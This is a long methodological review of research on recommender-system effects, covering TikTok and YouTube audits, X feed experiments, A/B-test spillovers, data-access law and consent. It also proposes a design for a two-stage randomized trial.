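Ronald Robertson and colleagues used surveys and browser records from American volunteers during the 2018 and 2020 elections to compare the news sources Google Search showed people with the sources they chose (*Nature*, 2023). The sources people chose, both from their search results and on the web overall, were more partisan and less reliable than those Google had shown them. This suggests that Google's ranking was not the main reason for their partisan reading. But people write their own searches, so the results already reflected their interests to some extent. Google has since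 placed AI-written answers above many results, and the study can't show how people choose when they may not need to click at all.

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, applied the same distinction to the logs of a mobile news app from January to June 2026. The logs covered 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. They also included the news categories people said they wanted, so Park could compare what people asked for, what the system recommended and what people opened.

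For 77% of users, the category they clicked on most was among their stated preferences. When Park shuffled those preferences among users, the figure was still 62%. Many people choose and read the same popular categories, so a profile can look accurate even if it contains little information about its owner.

The link between recommendations and clicks was weaker. Park had a recommendation list from the same day for 11,440 clicks, and the clicked article was on the list 11.3% of the time. Lists drawn at random from all the articles recommended to anyone that day would have been expected to include 9.1% of the clicked articles, so the personalized lists matched about 250 more clicks than expected by chance. Most clicks came from elsewhere in the app, with headline sections alone accounting for 65%. An audit of the recommendation list alone would have missed most of what people read, which supports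 Bodo and colleagues' decision to follow people instead of single algorithms.

The 11.3% doesn't show that the recommendations caused those clicks. The logs contain the lists the system generated, whether or not anyone scrolled down to read them. They don't show whether a click came before or after the list. They also record only that someone opened an article, and that person may have closed it after one sentence.

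People's reading looked much narrower than their recommendations largely because they clicked on few articles. The largest category made up 37% of recommended items and 69% of clicks, but someone who clicks five times can't cover more than five categories, while her lists may contain hundreds of articles. To correct for this, Park repeatedly drew a random sample of each person's recommendations, with as many items as she had clicked. On a measure of how evenly items were spread over categories, the average gap between recommendations and clicks was 0.288 before the correction. Afterwards it was 0.032 among people with at least five clicks and close to zero among those with at least ten.

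Some narrowing remained on another measure, the sum of the squared shares of each category. Someone who splits her reading equally between two categories scores 0.5, and someone who reads only one scores 1. Among the 251 people with the fullest records, clicks scored 0.082 higher than an equal number of recommendations. The difference may reflect people's tastes or what the app put in its headline sections.

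### Do likes change what comes next?

Many TikTok users believe that liking a video brings them more videos like it. Masood and colleagues tested this with the donated histories, 66 of which included a list of likes. They used a model that processes images and sound to represent each video as 100 numbers, and from these they calculated how different any two videos were. For example, two gaming videos were 28 apart, while a gaming video and a concert video were about 57 apart. For about 83,000 likes, they compared the liked video with the ones that came just before and just after it.

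Videos shown after a like were further from the liked video than those shown before it, by 4.60 on average when the researchers compared 10 videos on each side, by 0.78 with 50 and by 0.35 with 100. If a like brought in similar videos, the later ones should have been closer. Results for about 40,000 shares were similar. The conference slides, *Quantifying TikTok Using Vision Language Models*, conclude that likes "do not influence the future", while the paper says only that they influence later recommendations "very little". The paper also suggests that TikTok's slow reaction gives people time to steer their feeds.

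The data don't establish either conclusion. People often like a video in the middle of a run of similar ones, as the paper points out. The videos before a like are therefore unusually similar to the liked video, and the similarity will tend to fall when the run ends, whether or not the like has any effect. Suppose cooking normally makes up 10% of our viewer's feed but reaches 40% one evening, and she likes a dumpling video at that point. Afterwards the share is 20%. A comparison of before and after shows a drop by half, but without the like the share might have gone straight back to 10%. To measure the like's effect, researchers would need a comparison with similar runs in which people watched the video but didn't press like, which the paper doesn't have.

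Timing may also hide an effect. TikTok's website loads 5 to 11 videos at a time, and if the app does the same, TikTok had already chosen some of the next ten videos before the person pressed the button. Even 100 videos is less than a third of the 332 these users saw in an average day, so the comparison would miss a change that didn't appear until the next day.

Experiments with scripted accounts suggest a longer-term effect. Mosnar and colleagues ran each account four times, about a day apart, to give TikTok time to respond. At first, accounts that liked videos or followed creators received more exploratory recommendations (videos outside their known interests), but later they received strongly personalized ones. Both results could be right, because a like might lead TikTok to recommend new kinds of videos for a while, which is one explanation Masood and colleagues suggest, and still make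 the feed more personalized over the following days. The scripted evidence is uncertain too, because TikTok may have ignored some of those accounts' likes.

Real users have usually watched a video before they like it, so the like may add little to what TikTok has already inferred from that. Kaplan and colleagues showed that watching and skipping change a feed within 200 videos, but the accounts in their study never liked anything.

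Donated records can support the opposite conclusion. Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, analysed the histories of 347 users and concluded that liking and following were the main drivers of personalization. They counted a video as personalized if, for example, it shared a hashtag with one that the person had recently liked. But someone who loves cooking will like cooking videos and also watch them to the end, which leads to more of them being shown, so a match with her likes doesn't show that liking caused the recommendation. Hashtags are also unreliable. Masood and colleagues found #reddye on both a video about hair and a video about food colouring.

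Copied accounts like those Kaplan and colleagues built could settle the question. One copy would watch and like every cooking video, and another would watch them for just as long without liking any.

### People who labelled their own feeds

A log can show that someone watched a video about school meals, but not whether she thought it was political. For *What's Political on TikTok?*, published in 2026, Greenfield, Wang and colleagues asked the viewers. Between July and September 2023, 366 American adults installed a browser extension, logged in to their own TikTok accounts and scrolled through their feeds. The extension added a question to each video about whether it was political and why. Everyone had to label at least 40 videos, and the researchers collected 15,154 labels.

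On average, people considered 16.85% of their videos political. Older people and those more interested in politics reported higher shares. When several people had seen the same video, they agreed in 78% of cases on whether it was political but gave different reasons in 68%. A researcher who sorted the videos alone would have missed these disagreements.

Other studies give very different figures for Facebook, depending on what they counted. Greenfield and colleagues cite research conducted with Facebook's owner, Meta, which found that political news made up 3.9% of people's feeds and civic content 6.9%. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), which uses donated data, puts political content at about 18% of potential exposure, meaning everything available from sources that people had chosen to follow. Facebook's ranking may leave much of that content out of their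 feeds.

The feeds were personal, but people were less cut off from each other's experience than Bodo and colleagues' idea of a unique "cocoon" for each person suggests. Videos that more than one participant had seen accounted for 37% of the labels, which is a lot of overlap for a study of only 366 people.

However, measuring a feed this way may change it, because someone who stops to write an explanation keeps the video on screen longer, and TikTok may treat the extra time as interest.

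### Phones, changing websites and missing files

Robin could not record what people saw on their phones. Phone apps run separately from one another, and most don't accept plug-ins, so an outsider can't easily record what they show. Bodo and colleagues called this their most important limitation, and it has become more serious as people have moved from computers to phones. Greenfield and colleagues' participants also used TikTok in a browser. So did people in a separate part of Masood and colleagues' study, and some of them said that it felt unfamiliar.

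Donation avoids this problem because the platform compiles the export from a person's use on any device. But the platform also decides what to include and can change the format at any time. Some of the files that Masood and colleagues received had no likes or shares, and the lists in the others were incomplete. The researchers could retrieve details for only about 70% of the videos in each history, partly because others had disappeared or become private.

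Robin needed a separate filter for each website to remove private information. A small change to a page could break a filter without anyone noticing, which would put participants' passwords or messages into the research data.

### What the law allows

European data protection law treats information about someone's health or political opinions as especially sensitive. A record of the websites they visit can reveal both, so Bodo and colleagues concluded that they needed each participant's explicit consent. They were working under a 1995 directive, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced in May 2018. The GDPR is more favorable to research and makes allowance for scientists who can't name every question in advance. It also gives people the right to obtain their own data from companies, and Vombatkere and colleagues got their data from users who had exercised that right.

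Researchers should delete personal data when they no longer need them, but other scientists may want to check the results years later. Bodo and colleagues planned to delete their raw data five years after their last publication, and Masood and colleagues two years after theirs.

In 2017 it was also unclear whether platforms' terms of service bound researchers. Twitter's terms were fairly open to research and Facebook's were not. Copyright and the special European protection for databases may also cover the pages a plug-in copies, although the EU adopted an exception for research in 2019. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets, which may protect algorithms, makes an exception for journalists but not for academics.

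### Consent and surveillance

Bodo and colleagues describe facing an almost unresolvable paradox. To find out how companies profile people, they had to collect more about each participant than any single company would, because they wanted to follow participants from one service to the next. In response, they recorded only listed websites and let a joint committee with an outside member veto decisions about the panel. They also suggest that researchers who can choose between methods should consider how intrusive each one is.

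Asking for consent complicates the research, because a full explanation is long and may frighten people away, and participants who remember that someone is watching may behave differently. But burying the details in small print would be worse, because the researcher would be copying a practice that many users already object to.

A participant's consent doesn't cover other people, such as the friends whose posts and replies appear in her feed and messages. Bodo and colleagues intended their filters to remove information about anyone who hadn't agreed to take part, but admitted that they couldn't guarantee it. Donated files raise the same problem if they include messages or comments.

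The more recent studies handled consent differently. Park analysed the news app's logs without asking users for separate consent, reasoning that the study changed nothing in the app and reported only totals. Only authorized staff of the platform could see the raw logs, so outsiders can't check the results against them. Masood and colleagues had consent to use people's histories, but in their browser study they secretly removed up to 30% of some people's videos and didn't tell them afterwards. Their university's ethics office had approved this. Hiding a few videos for ten minutes is unlikely to hurt anyone, but not telling people about it is odd in a study of how well they understand their feeds.

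### Who volunteers

In a trial of Robin's consent form, half of the people who saw it agreed to take part, and a slightly smaller share agreed once real recruitment began. Bodo and colleagues worried that people who care most about privacy would be the least likely to join. Those people are also the most likely to resist recommendations by avoiding them or sending misleading signals.

Relying on volunteers can make resistance look rarer or more common than it is. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users resist recommendations, and half of the other 800 agree to share their records. If the resisters are wary and only a quarter of them agree, the sample contains 50 resisters and 400 others, and resistance appears to be 11% instead of 20%. If they are curious about algorithms and three-quarters agree, it appears to be 27%.

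Researchers usually check whether their volunteers resemble the population in age or sex, but volunteers who match on these may still differ in other ways, such as how wary they are. Greenfield and colleagues surveyed 1,126 people, of whom 458 were eligible and 375 completed the labelling. The original and final groups did not differ significantly in age, sex or ethnicity, but the study did not measure wariness. Masood and colleagues call their donors a close match for TikTok's audience, yet 60% of them were aged 18 to 24, compared with 36% of the platform's users, and only 4% were 35 or older, compared with 30%. The study also excluded histories with fewer than 1,000 videos, so it provides little evidence about people who rarely use the app.

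An established panel allows a better check, because researchers can use members' earlier survey answers to compare those who accepted the plug-in with those who refused. If an earlier survey asked about privacy, researchers could compare the two groups' attitudes to it and give more weight to the wary people who joined. This would help only if those people behave like the wary people who refused.

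Platform logs don't depend on volunteers, but they contain little about users who are rarely active. Park could compare stated preferences with clicks for only 698 of 1,583 users.

### Asking the platforms for their records

Bodo and colleagues relied on volunteers because they could not get the companies' own data. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act now lets some researchers request such data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

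The article gives researchers two separate rights. Researchers, including those at non-profit organizations, can ask for data that are already public on the platform, such as posts and their view counts. "Vetted" researchers can also request non-public data. They apply through a national regulator, and must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections or to children, or what platforms do to reduce those risks. A company can ask the regulator to change a request if it doesn't have the data, or if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

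This route has been open for just over a year, since the detailed rules for non-public data took effect on 29 October 2025. The rules mention individual users' histories of exposure and engagement, the data used to personalize recommendations, and the results of companies' own experiments. To find out whether a like changes a feed without relying on incomplete exports, researchers would need this data.

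Companies have not always cooperated with researchers, even over public data. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access to such data too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches, including obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Access under Article 40 could remove much of the volunteer problem, since researchers wouldn't have to recruit the people whose records they study. But the records would cover one company's service at a time, whereas Robin could track a person from a search engine to a newspaper and link both visits to her survey answers.

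## Measuring benefit and harm when users respond

Even a company's complete logs record only what people did with the feed they had. To find out whether a recommender helps or harms people, researchers have to compare that feed with an alternative, and the comparison can give badly wrong results if they assume that users are passive.

Suppose a feed shows a man ten partisan posts a week and he opens 20% of them, so he reads two. The platform then changes its ranking and shows him twenty, but he is tired of such posts and opens only 10%, so he still reads two. Researchers who assume that he still opens 20% will estimate that he reads four, and conclude that the change doubled his partisan reading.

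A user who now scrolls past eighteen partisan posts a week instead of eight may be affected even if he opens no more of them, since headlines alone may mislead or anger him. The system may also treat his skips as a sign of lower interest and show him fewer of these posts the next month. Researchers therefore need to measure both what users see and what they open, for long enough to detect how the system responds.

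Averages can also hide harm to a minority of users. Suppose 100 people get a new feed. Seventy rely on it and gain one unit of well-being each, twenty ignore it and gain nothing, and ten try to resist it, fail and lose four units each. The average change is (70 − 40) / 100 = +0.3 units, the same as if everyone had gained 0.3. If the ten then leave the platform, the average among the other ninety rises to about 0.78, so a survey of current users would make the feed look better because it had driven away the people it harmed.

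Whether gains of 1 for seventy users outweigh losses of 4 for ten others is an ethical question, and readers can't consider it properly if a study reports only the average change of +0.3.

### Different meanings of "effect"

The effect of a recommender can mean the effect of a single item, of a whole feed, or of users and the system adapting to each other over months.

| Question | Comparison | What stays the same |
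|---|---|---|
| What does showing an item do? | A feed with the item and the same feed without it | The rest of the feed and everyone else's feed |
| What does a whole feed do? | People with a personalized feed and people with, say, a chronological one | Most other people's feeds, and so most of what people post and what the system learns |
| What does the loop do over months? | Whole populations that use different systems | Nothing on the platform, since users, creators and the system can all adjust |

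Measuring harm right after a post and measuring it over months can give different results. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that Twitter users, asked how they felt after each post, had a worse opinion of their political opponents after posts selected by engagement-based ranking than after posts from a chronological feed. But when researchers moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for up to three months, hostility between political camps did not measurably change. Both findings can be true, because irritation at a post may fade quickly, or people may already have firm opinions of their opponents.

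### Why the comparison group is not untouched

A typical trial on a platform gives a new ranking to a small share of users and compares them with the rest. The two groups normally train the same system, so one group's behavior can affect what the other is shown. Drug trials usually avoid this problem because one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient.

If researchers move a user to a chronological feed for three months, the algorithm keeps learning from everyone else, and creators keep making posts that suit it. Some of those posts still reach the user. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that a chronological feed contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and reshared. The user may also follow accounts that the platform once recommended. The trial therefore measures the effect of leaving the personalized feed while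 everyone else stays on it, not the effect of removing personalization from the whole platform.

People with the new ranking also influence the comparison group. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, studied a test on a recommender with millions of users. The system boosted recently published items in randomly chosen countries. People in the other countries also began engaging more with recent items, especially where their tastes overlapped with those in the boosted countries. The likely reason is that the boost produced data about which new items were good, and the shared system used that data everywhere. Brennan and colleagues caution that they compared countries before and during the test, which is weaker evidence than a randomized comparison of the overlap itself.

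Li, Wang and Wang (2025) prove in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* that data sharing can even make the worse algorithm look better. In an invented example, half of viewers like football videos and 60% like videos about baking bread. A cautious algorithm, which always shows whatever has done best so far, happens to start with football and never shows the baking videos. A curious algorithm picks between the two at random in one slot out of ten and shows the better one in the rest.

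| | Viewers who like what they see, cautious algorithm | Viewers who like what they see, curious algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Each algorithm runs alone | 50% | 59.5% |
| Both share data in a trial | 60% | 59.5% |

In the trial, the algorithm that experiments less learns about bread videos from the one that experiments more, without taking the losses that come from experimenting. The company picks the algorithm that experiments less, so the next new kind of video goes untested.

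Li and colleagues show that the reversal happens when the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too little. If it is worse because it explores too much, the trial still identifies the better algorithm. They also propose a check that fits the way companies usually introduce changes, which is to gradually give the apparent winner to more users. If overall results get worse as more users receive it, the trial probably identified the wrong algorithm.

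Brennan and colleagues compared ways to prevent the problem in a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items. The ordinary design sometimes overestimated how often people would follow an algorithm's recommendations by almost ten times. Training each algorithm only on its own users' data reduced the error, but left both algorithms with less data to learn from. Assigning clusters of similar users to one algorithm reduced the error less and gave less precise results, but did not leave either algorithm short of data.

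### Switching a feed on and off

The newest large feed experiment tested switching in both directions between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active American users to stay on one randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. They did not need X's cooperation because users can switch feeds themselves. Before the study, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one.

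The table compares people who had to switch with people who started on the same feed and kept it. None of the differences in the last column is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Gives priority to issues important to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
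| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions to the right, but switching it off did not move them back. The last row suggests this is because the algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some people followed those accounts. Posts from those accounts would then still appear in a chronological feed, which consists of posts from accounts that one follows. Gauthier and colleagues worked out what participants' chronological feeds would have contained at the end. For people who had switched to the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%.

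An earlier recommendation can continue to affect what people see if it led them to follow someone. Researchers who treat users as passive would expect the algorithm's influence to end when it is switched off.

Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed are more easily influenced by the algorithm, or react against it differently, for reasons the researchers did not measure. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the two groups to match on age, education and similar characteristics, and the asymmetry remained, but they acknowledge that personality could still play a part. The people who switched the algorithm on also came from a fairly small group of 1,206.

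The experiment found no effect on party loyalty, hostility between the parties or well-being. A change of opinion is not in itself a harm or a benefit, and conservatives and liberals would probably judge this one differently. Researchers who want to call it a harm need a standard that does not depend on which side gained, such as whether people became less accurately informed.

The Facebook and Instagram experiment ran during the 2020 American election, in cooperation with Meta. Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one changed the political content people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. The experiment tested only switching the ranked feed off, so it could have missed an effect that had built up over years through the accounts people followed. The X result makes this plausible, but it doesn't show that this happened on Facebook, which has a different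 algorithm and different users.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* adds that the Facebook study could not capture changes in what people post. If angry posts get more readers under a ranked feed, people may write more of them, and those posts will also reach people with chronological feeds.

The null result is still useful to anyone who wants to let people opt out, because it indicates that an adult who turns off the ranking after years of use should not expect her politics to change within three months. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) likewise reports small effects from brief exposure in three experiments, which varied how one-sided the recommendations about gun policy and the minimum wage were in a YouTube-like setting.

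### Accounts that replay real histories

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) compares people's own choices with what YouTube recommends. It uses 125 viewing histories selected from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the company Nielsen had recorded. Of these, 32 came from people who watched mostly centrist news and 93 from heavy viewers of far-right channels, who are rare.

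For each real person's watch history, four scripted accounts watched the first 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed only the recommendations. One always took the top video in the list beside the player, another picked at random from that list, and the last picked at random from the homepage.

The accounts that relied on recommendations ended up watching less partisan videos than the real people had. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the number of far-right videos in a viewer's history. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so twenty more would widen it by roughly half to three-quarters of a standard deviation.

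Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested how quickly YouTube responds when someone's tastes change. Accounts with a far-right history switched to watching the videos in a centrist viewer's history. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the list beside the player within about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90. The recommendations moderated more slowly if the account had watched 120 far-right videos instead of 30. People with long histories may therefore have to work harder to change their homepage than the accounts in most scripted tests.

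The researchers conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect. The experiment supports the second conclusion for people who stop choosing and accept whatever comes next. The first is harder to establish because the viewers chose their videos in 2021 and 2022 from pages that YouTube had filled with recommendations, so their real histories reflect more than preference. If those recommendations had helped form a taste for far-right videos, the method would count that taste as the person's own.

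The design also leaves out the most common kind of use, in which someone accepts some recommendations and ignores others. A recommender could offer mostly moderate videos and the occasional extreme one, and a viewer who opens only the extreme ones would end up watching very partisan videos. An account that picks at random would not reveal this effect. To find it, researchers would need to know which recommendations real people accept.

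Other limits are more practical. The histories came from desktop computers, the accounts compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the results apply only to YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019. YouTube's algorithm could also learn little about other users from about 150 accounts, so the experiment measures the effect on one viewer while the rest of the system stays as it is.

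### Reminders to sleep that kept people awake

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign to get people to sleep, which backfired when the recommender learned from their responses. In the spring of 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users had 28 celebrities record videos telling viewers that it was late. For a week, the platform raised these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. Each person received at most one boosted reminder, while the app shows the average user about 400 videos a day.

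Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18% compared with users who had no boost. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks after the campaign. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, as did 2.3% of the comparison group. The researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who received one because of the campaign. That percentage is probably too high because they divided the increase by the average night use of all users, many of whom are asleep at 3 a.m., whereas people who receive a reminder at that hour are awake and on the app.

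Anyone who evaluated the campaign by counting reminders and assuming that a fixed share of viewers would put the phone down would have reported a success. A one-week trial would have shown the immediate increase but not how long it lasted.

The researchers discuss whether the treatment also affected the comparison group. Both groups shared a recommender, so what it learned from the treated 10% could have changed other people's feeds in the same direction, making the measured difference smaller than the real effect. They think this spillover was limited because the treatment group was small and each person's feed depends mainly on that person's own history.

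They describe the later recommendations as better matched to people's tastes, which may be true, but they measured time on the app, not sleep. The extra use is a gain by the platform's usual standard and a harm by the campaign's, and more viewing data could not settle which standard is right.

### Modelling everyone at once

Trials that randomize individuals cannot show how changing the platform for everybody would reshape a public debate. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) tried to estimate this in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, using a model of the Italian debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022. One part of the model determines which posts by politicians and news outlets each user sees, and another determines which of those the user retweets.

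In the simulation, giving every user a chronological feed led them to retweet a wider range of accounts and reduced the separation between audiences in every month. Reminders to think about accuracy and short lessons about manipulation hardly affected the separation. All three measures reduced retweeting. Pisani and colleagues infer that, among these measures, changing what people see improves the debate more than changing how they respond.

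That conclusion depends on the same assumption as the example of the partisan posts. In the model, a user who sees a post from a given account is as likely to retweet it as she was the month before. When the simulated feed becomes chronological, people see different posts but respond to each account as before. The model also gives users no chance of retweeting an account they did not retweet the month before, so they cannot discover anyone new, and it does not let politicians and outlets change what they post. Real users might skip the new posts, which would weaken the effect, or find new accounts they like, which would strengthen it.

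The model reproduced the actual debate reasonably well. Its monthly estimates of engagement and diversity correlated with the real figures at about 0.85, and its estimates of separation at 0.61. But it fitted behaviour under Twitter's existing algorithm, and Cen and colleagues' proofs show why a good fit under one algorithm does not guarantee good predictions under another.

### Who gains and who loses

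In a trial, researchers see each person only with the new feed or only without it, so they can estimate the average difference between the groups but not how many people the feed made worse off. An average gain of 0.3 could come from 100 people who each gained 0.3, or from a group in which 70 people gained and 10 lost.

A simulation can run the same people through their lives twice. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) simulates 250 people who go to work and then choose a leisure activity, such as a restaurant, museum or park, always travelling by car. The benefit of an outing is the enjoyment minus the travel cost, so a popular but distant restaurant can be a worse choice than a decent café nearby. The recommenders learned from feedback for 59 simulated days, and the researchers measured the results on day 60.

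| Recommender | Average benefit of an outing | Worse off than without it | Better off than without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052 | | |
| Standard | 0.089 | 39.7% | 43.8% |
| Suggests only outings that are likely to be worth the trip | 0.231 | 32.2% | 51.0% |
| Suggests only outings unlikely to cause much regret | 0.242 | 31.3% | 51.8% |
| Knows everyone's preferences perfectly | 0.377 | 27.8% | 53.4% |

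The standard recommender raised the average benefit by only 0.037 and harmed almost as many people as it helped. Those it harmed lost 0.387 each on average, about ten times that gain. The gain is uncertain because the standard recommender's average benefit varied by 0.053 between runs of the simulation.

The two cautious recommenders did better partly because they made no suggestion on 62% and 45% of occasions, and let people choose for themselves. The paper somewhat overstates the improvement. It reports that the share of people harmed fell by roughly 30%, but a drop from 39.7% to 31.3% is about 21%. It also reports that the cautious recommenders closed two-thirds of the gap between the standard recommender and the perfect one, but the figures in the table give about half.

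Even when the recommender had perfect knowledge of people's preferences, 27.8% of the simulated drivers were worse off. One reason is that the drivers share the roads, and the recommender doesn't account for the traffic its own advice creates, so a suggestion that helps one driver can slow another.

The percentages describe invented people in a grid-shaped city and could be quite different for real people. A bad recommendation also matters more for outings than for videos, since someone who regrets a dumpling video has lost forty seconds and can skip the next one. The method of counting winners and losers separately still applies, as does the possibility that a recommender with a positive average effect leaves a large minority worse off.

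### Is pooling observations the only way?

Bodo and colleagues argued that only pooled observations of users can give a complete picture of the good and harm that personalization does. If they meant records of what people saw and did, these studies are evidence against the claim. Pooled records from X could show whether users of the algorithmic feed follow more conservative accounts than users of the chronological feed, but not whether the algorithm caused the difference, because users chose their own feeds. Gauthier and colleagues could test this because they assigned the feeds at random. Bodo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that it is hard to control for differences between people's circumstances when observing real users.

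The word "only" in the claim is right if aggregation includes experiments, but not if it means observation alone. A randomized trial also aggregates individual observations, and the sleep campaign's effect was visible only because the researchers could average over 200,000 people. An audit of the code would not have revealed the effect, because the code did what its engineers intended and the result depended on how people responded.

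Platforms have data that outside researchers' trials lack. Gauthier and colleagues had to rely on most participants' own reports of whether they had kept to their assigned feed, and their sample was too small to compare many kinds of user. A company knows which feed each person had. It can also see how the comparison group's feeds changed during a trial, which is necessary to detect spillovers.

Neither trials nor platform data directly measure whether people are better off. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied the feeds of 715 American users of X and describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold. Platforms also have no data on harms such as a friend losing sleep because of a group chat. And unless a company changes the system for a whole population, its data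 contain no example of that population under a different system.

### A study that would measure all of it

To measure spillovers as well as effects on individuals, researchers could randomize in two steps. They would first divide a platform's users into groups whose members mostly watch the same things, and randomly assign each group to have none, half or all of its members get the new ranking. In the groups where half get it, they would then choose those members at random. As far as possible, each group should have its own copy of the recommender, trained only on that group's data, so that data from one group does not alter the feeds in another.

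The table shows invented results for the number of partisan posts people read in a week.

| Regions where the new ranking goes to | People with the old ranking | People with the new ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.0 | |
| Half of the people | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Everybody | | 3.0 |

An ordinary trial corresponds to the middle row and would find an effect of 0.3. But people in those regions who kept the old ranking read 0.4 more posts than people in regions where nobody got the new ranking, because they share a recommender and friends with those who switched. Giving everybody the new ranking has an effect of 1.0, more than three times the ordinary estimate.

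Before the trial, researchers should use a survey and several weeks of logs to establish who usually relies on, ignores or resists recommendations. Sorting people afterwards would spoil the comparison, since the new ranking might turn some of them into resisters. Researchers could then report the result for each group and find, for example, that a tenth of users lose four units each. If a tenth of users resist, each condition needs 10,000 people to include 1,000 resisters.

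Researchers should log what people were shown separately from how they responded, including the posts they scrolled past, the accounts they followed, the buttons they pressed and the day they left. They should also keep surveying people who leave. To measure welfare, they could ask people at random moments how they feel about what they have just seen, ask again a week later whether the time was well spent, and track outcomes outside the app, such as hours of sleep or knowledge of the news. They would have to decide in advance which changes count as harm. Otherwise, a company could present extra viewing as a benefit even if people slept less.

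The trial should last at least six months, and some regions should then return to the old ranking for a few more months. The results from X and the sleep campaign both suggest that effects may outlast their cause, and researchers can measure by how much only after the change ends.

The main statistical weakness is the small number of regions. Thirty regions give only ten per condition, so a local election in two or three could produce a difference as large as the one in the table. Researchers can reduce this risk by matching similar regions before assigning them to conditions.

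Outsiders could do much of this without a platform's help. Like Gauthier and colleagues, they could pay people to use one feed or another, record what a smaller group sees and question everyone repeatedly, including about their sleep. But they couldn't change the ranking for a whole region to measure spillovers. The EU's rules may let them request the results of trials a company has already run, but don't let them make the company run this one.
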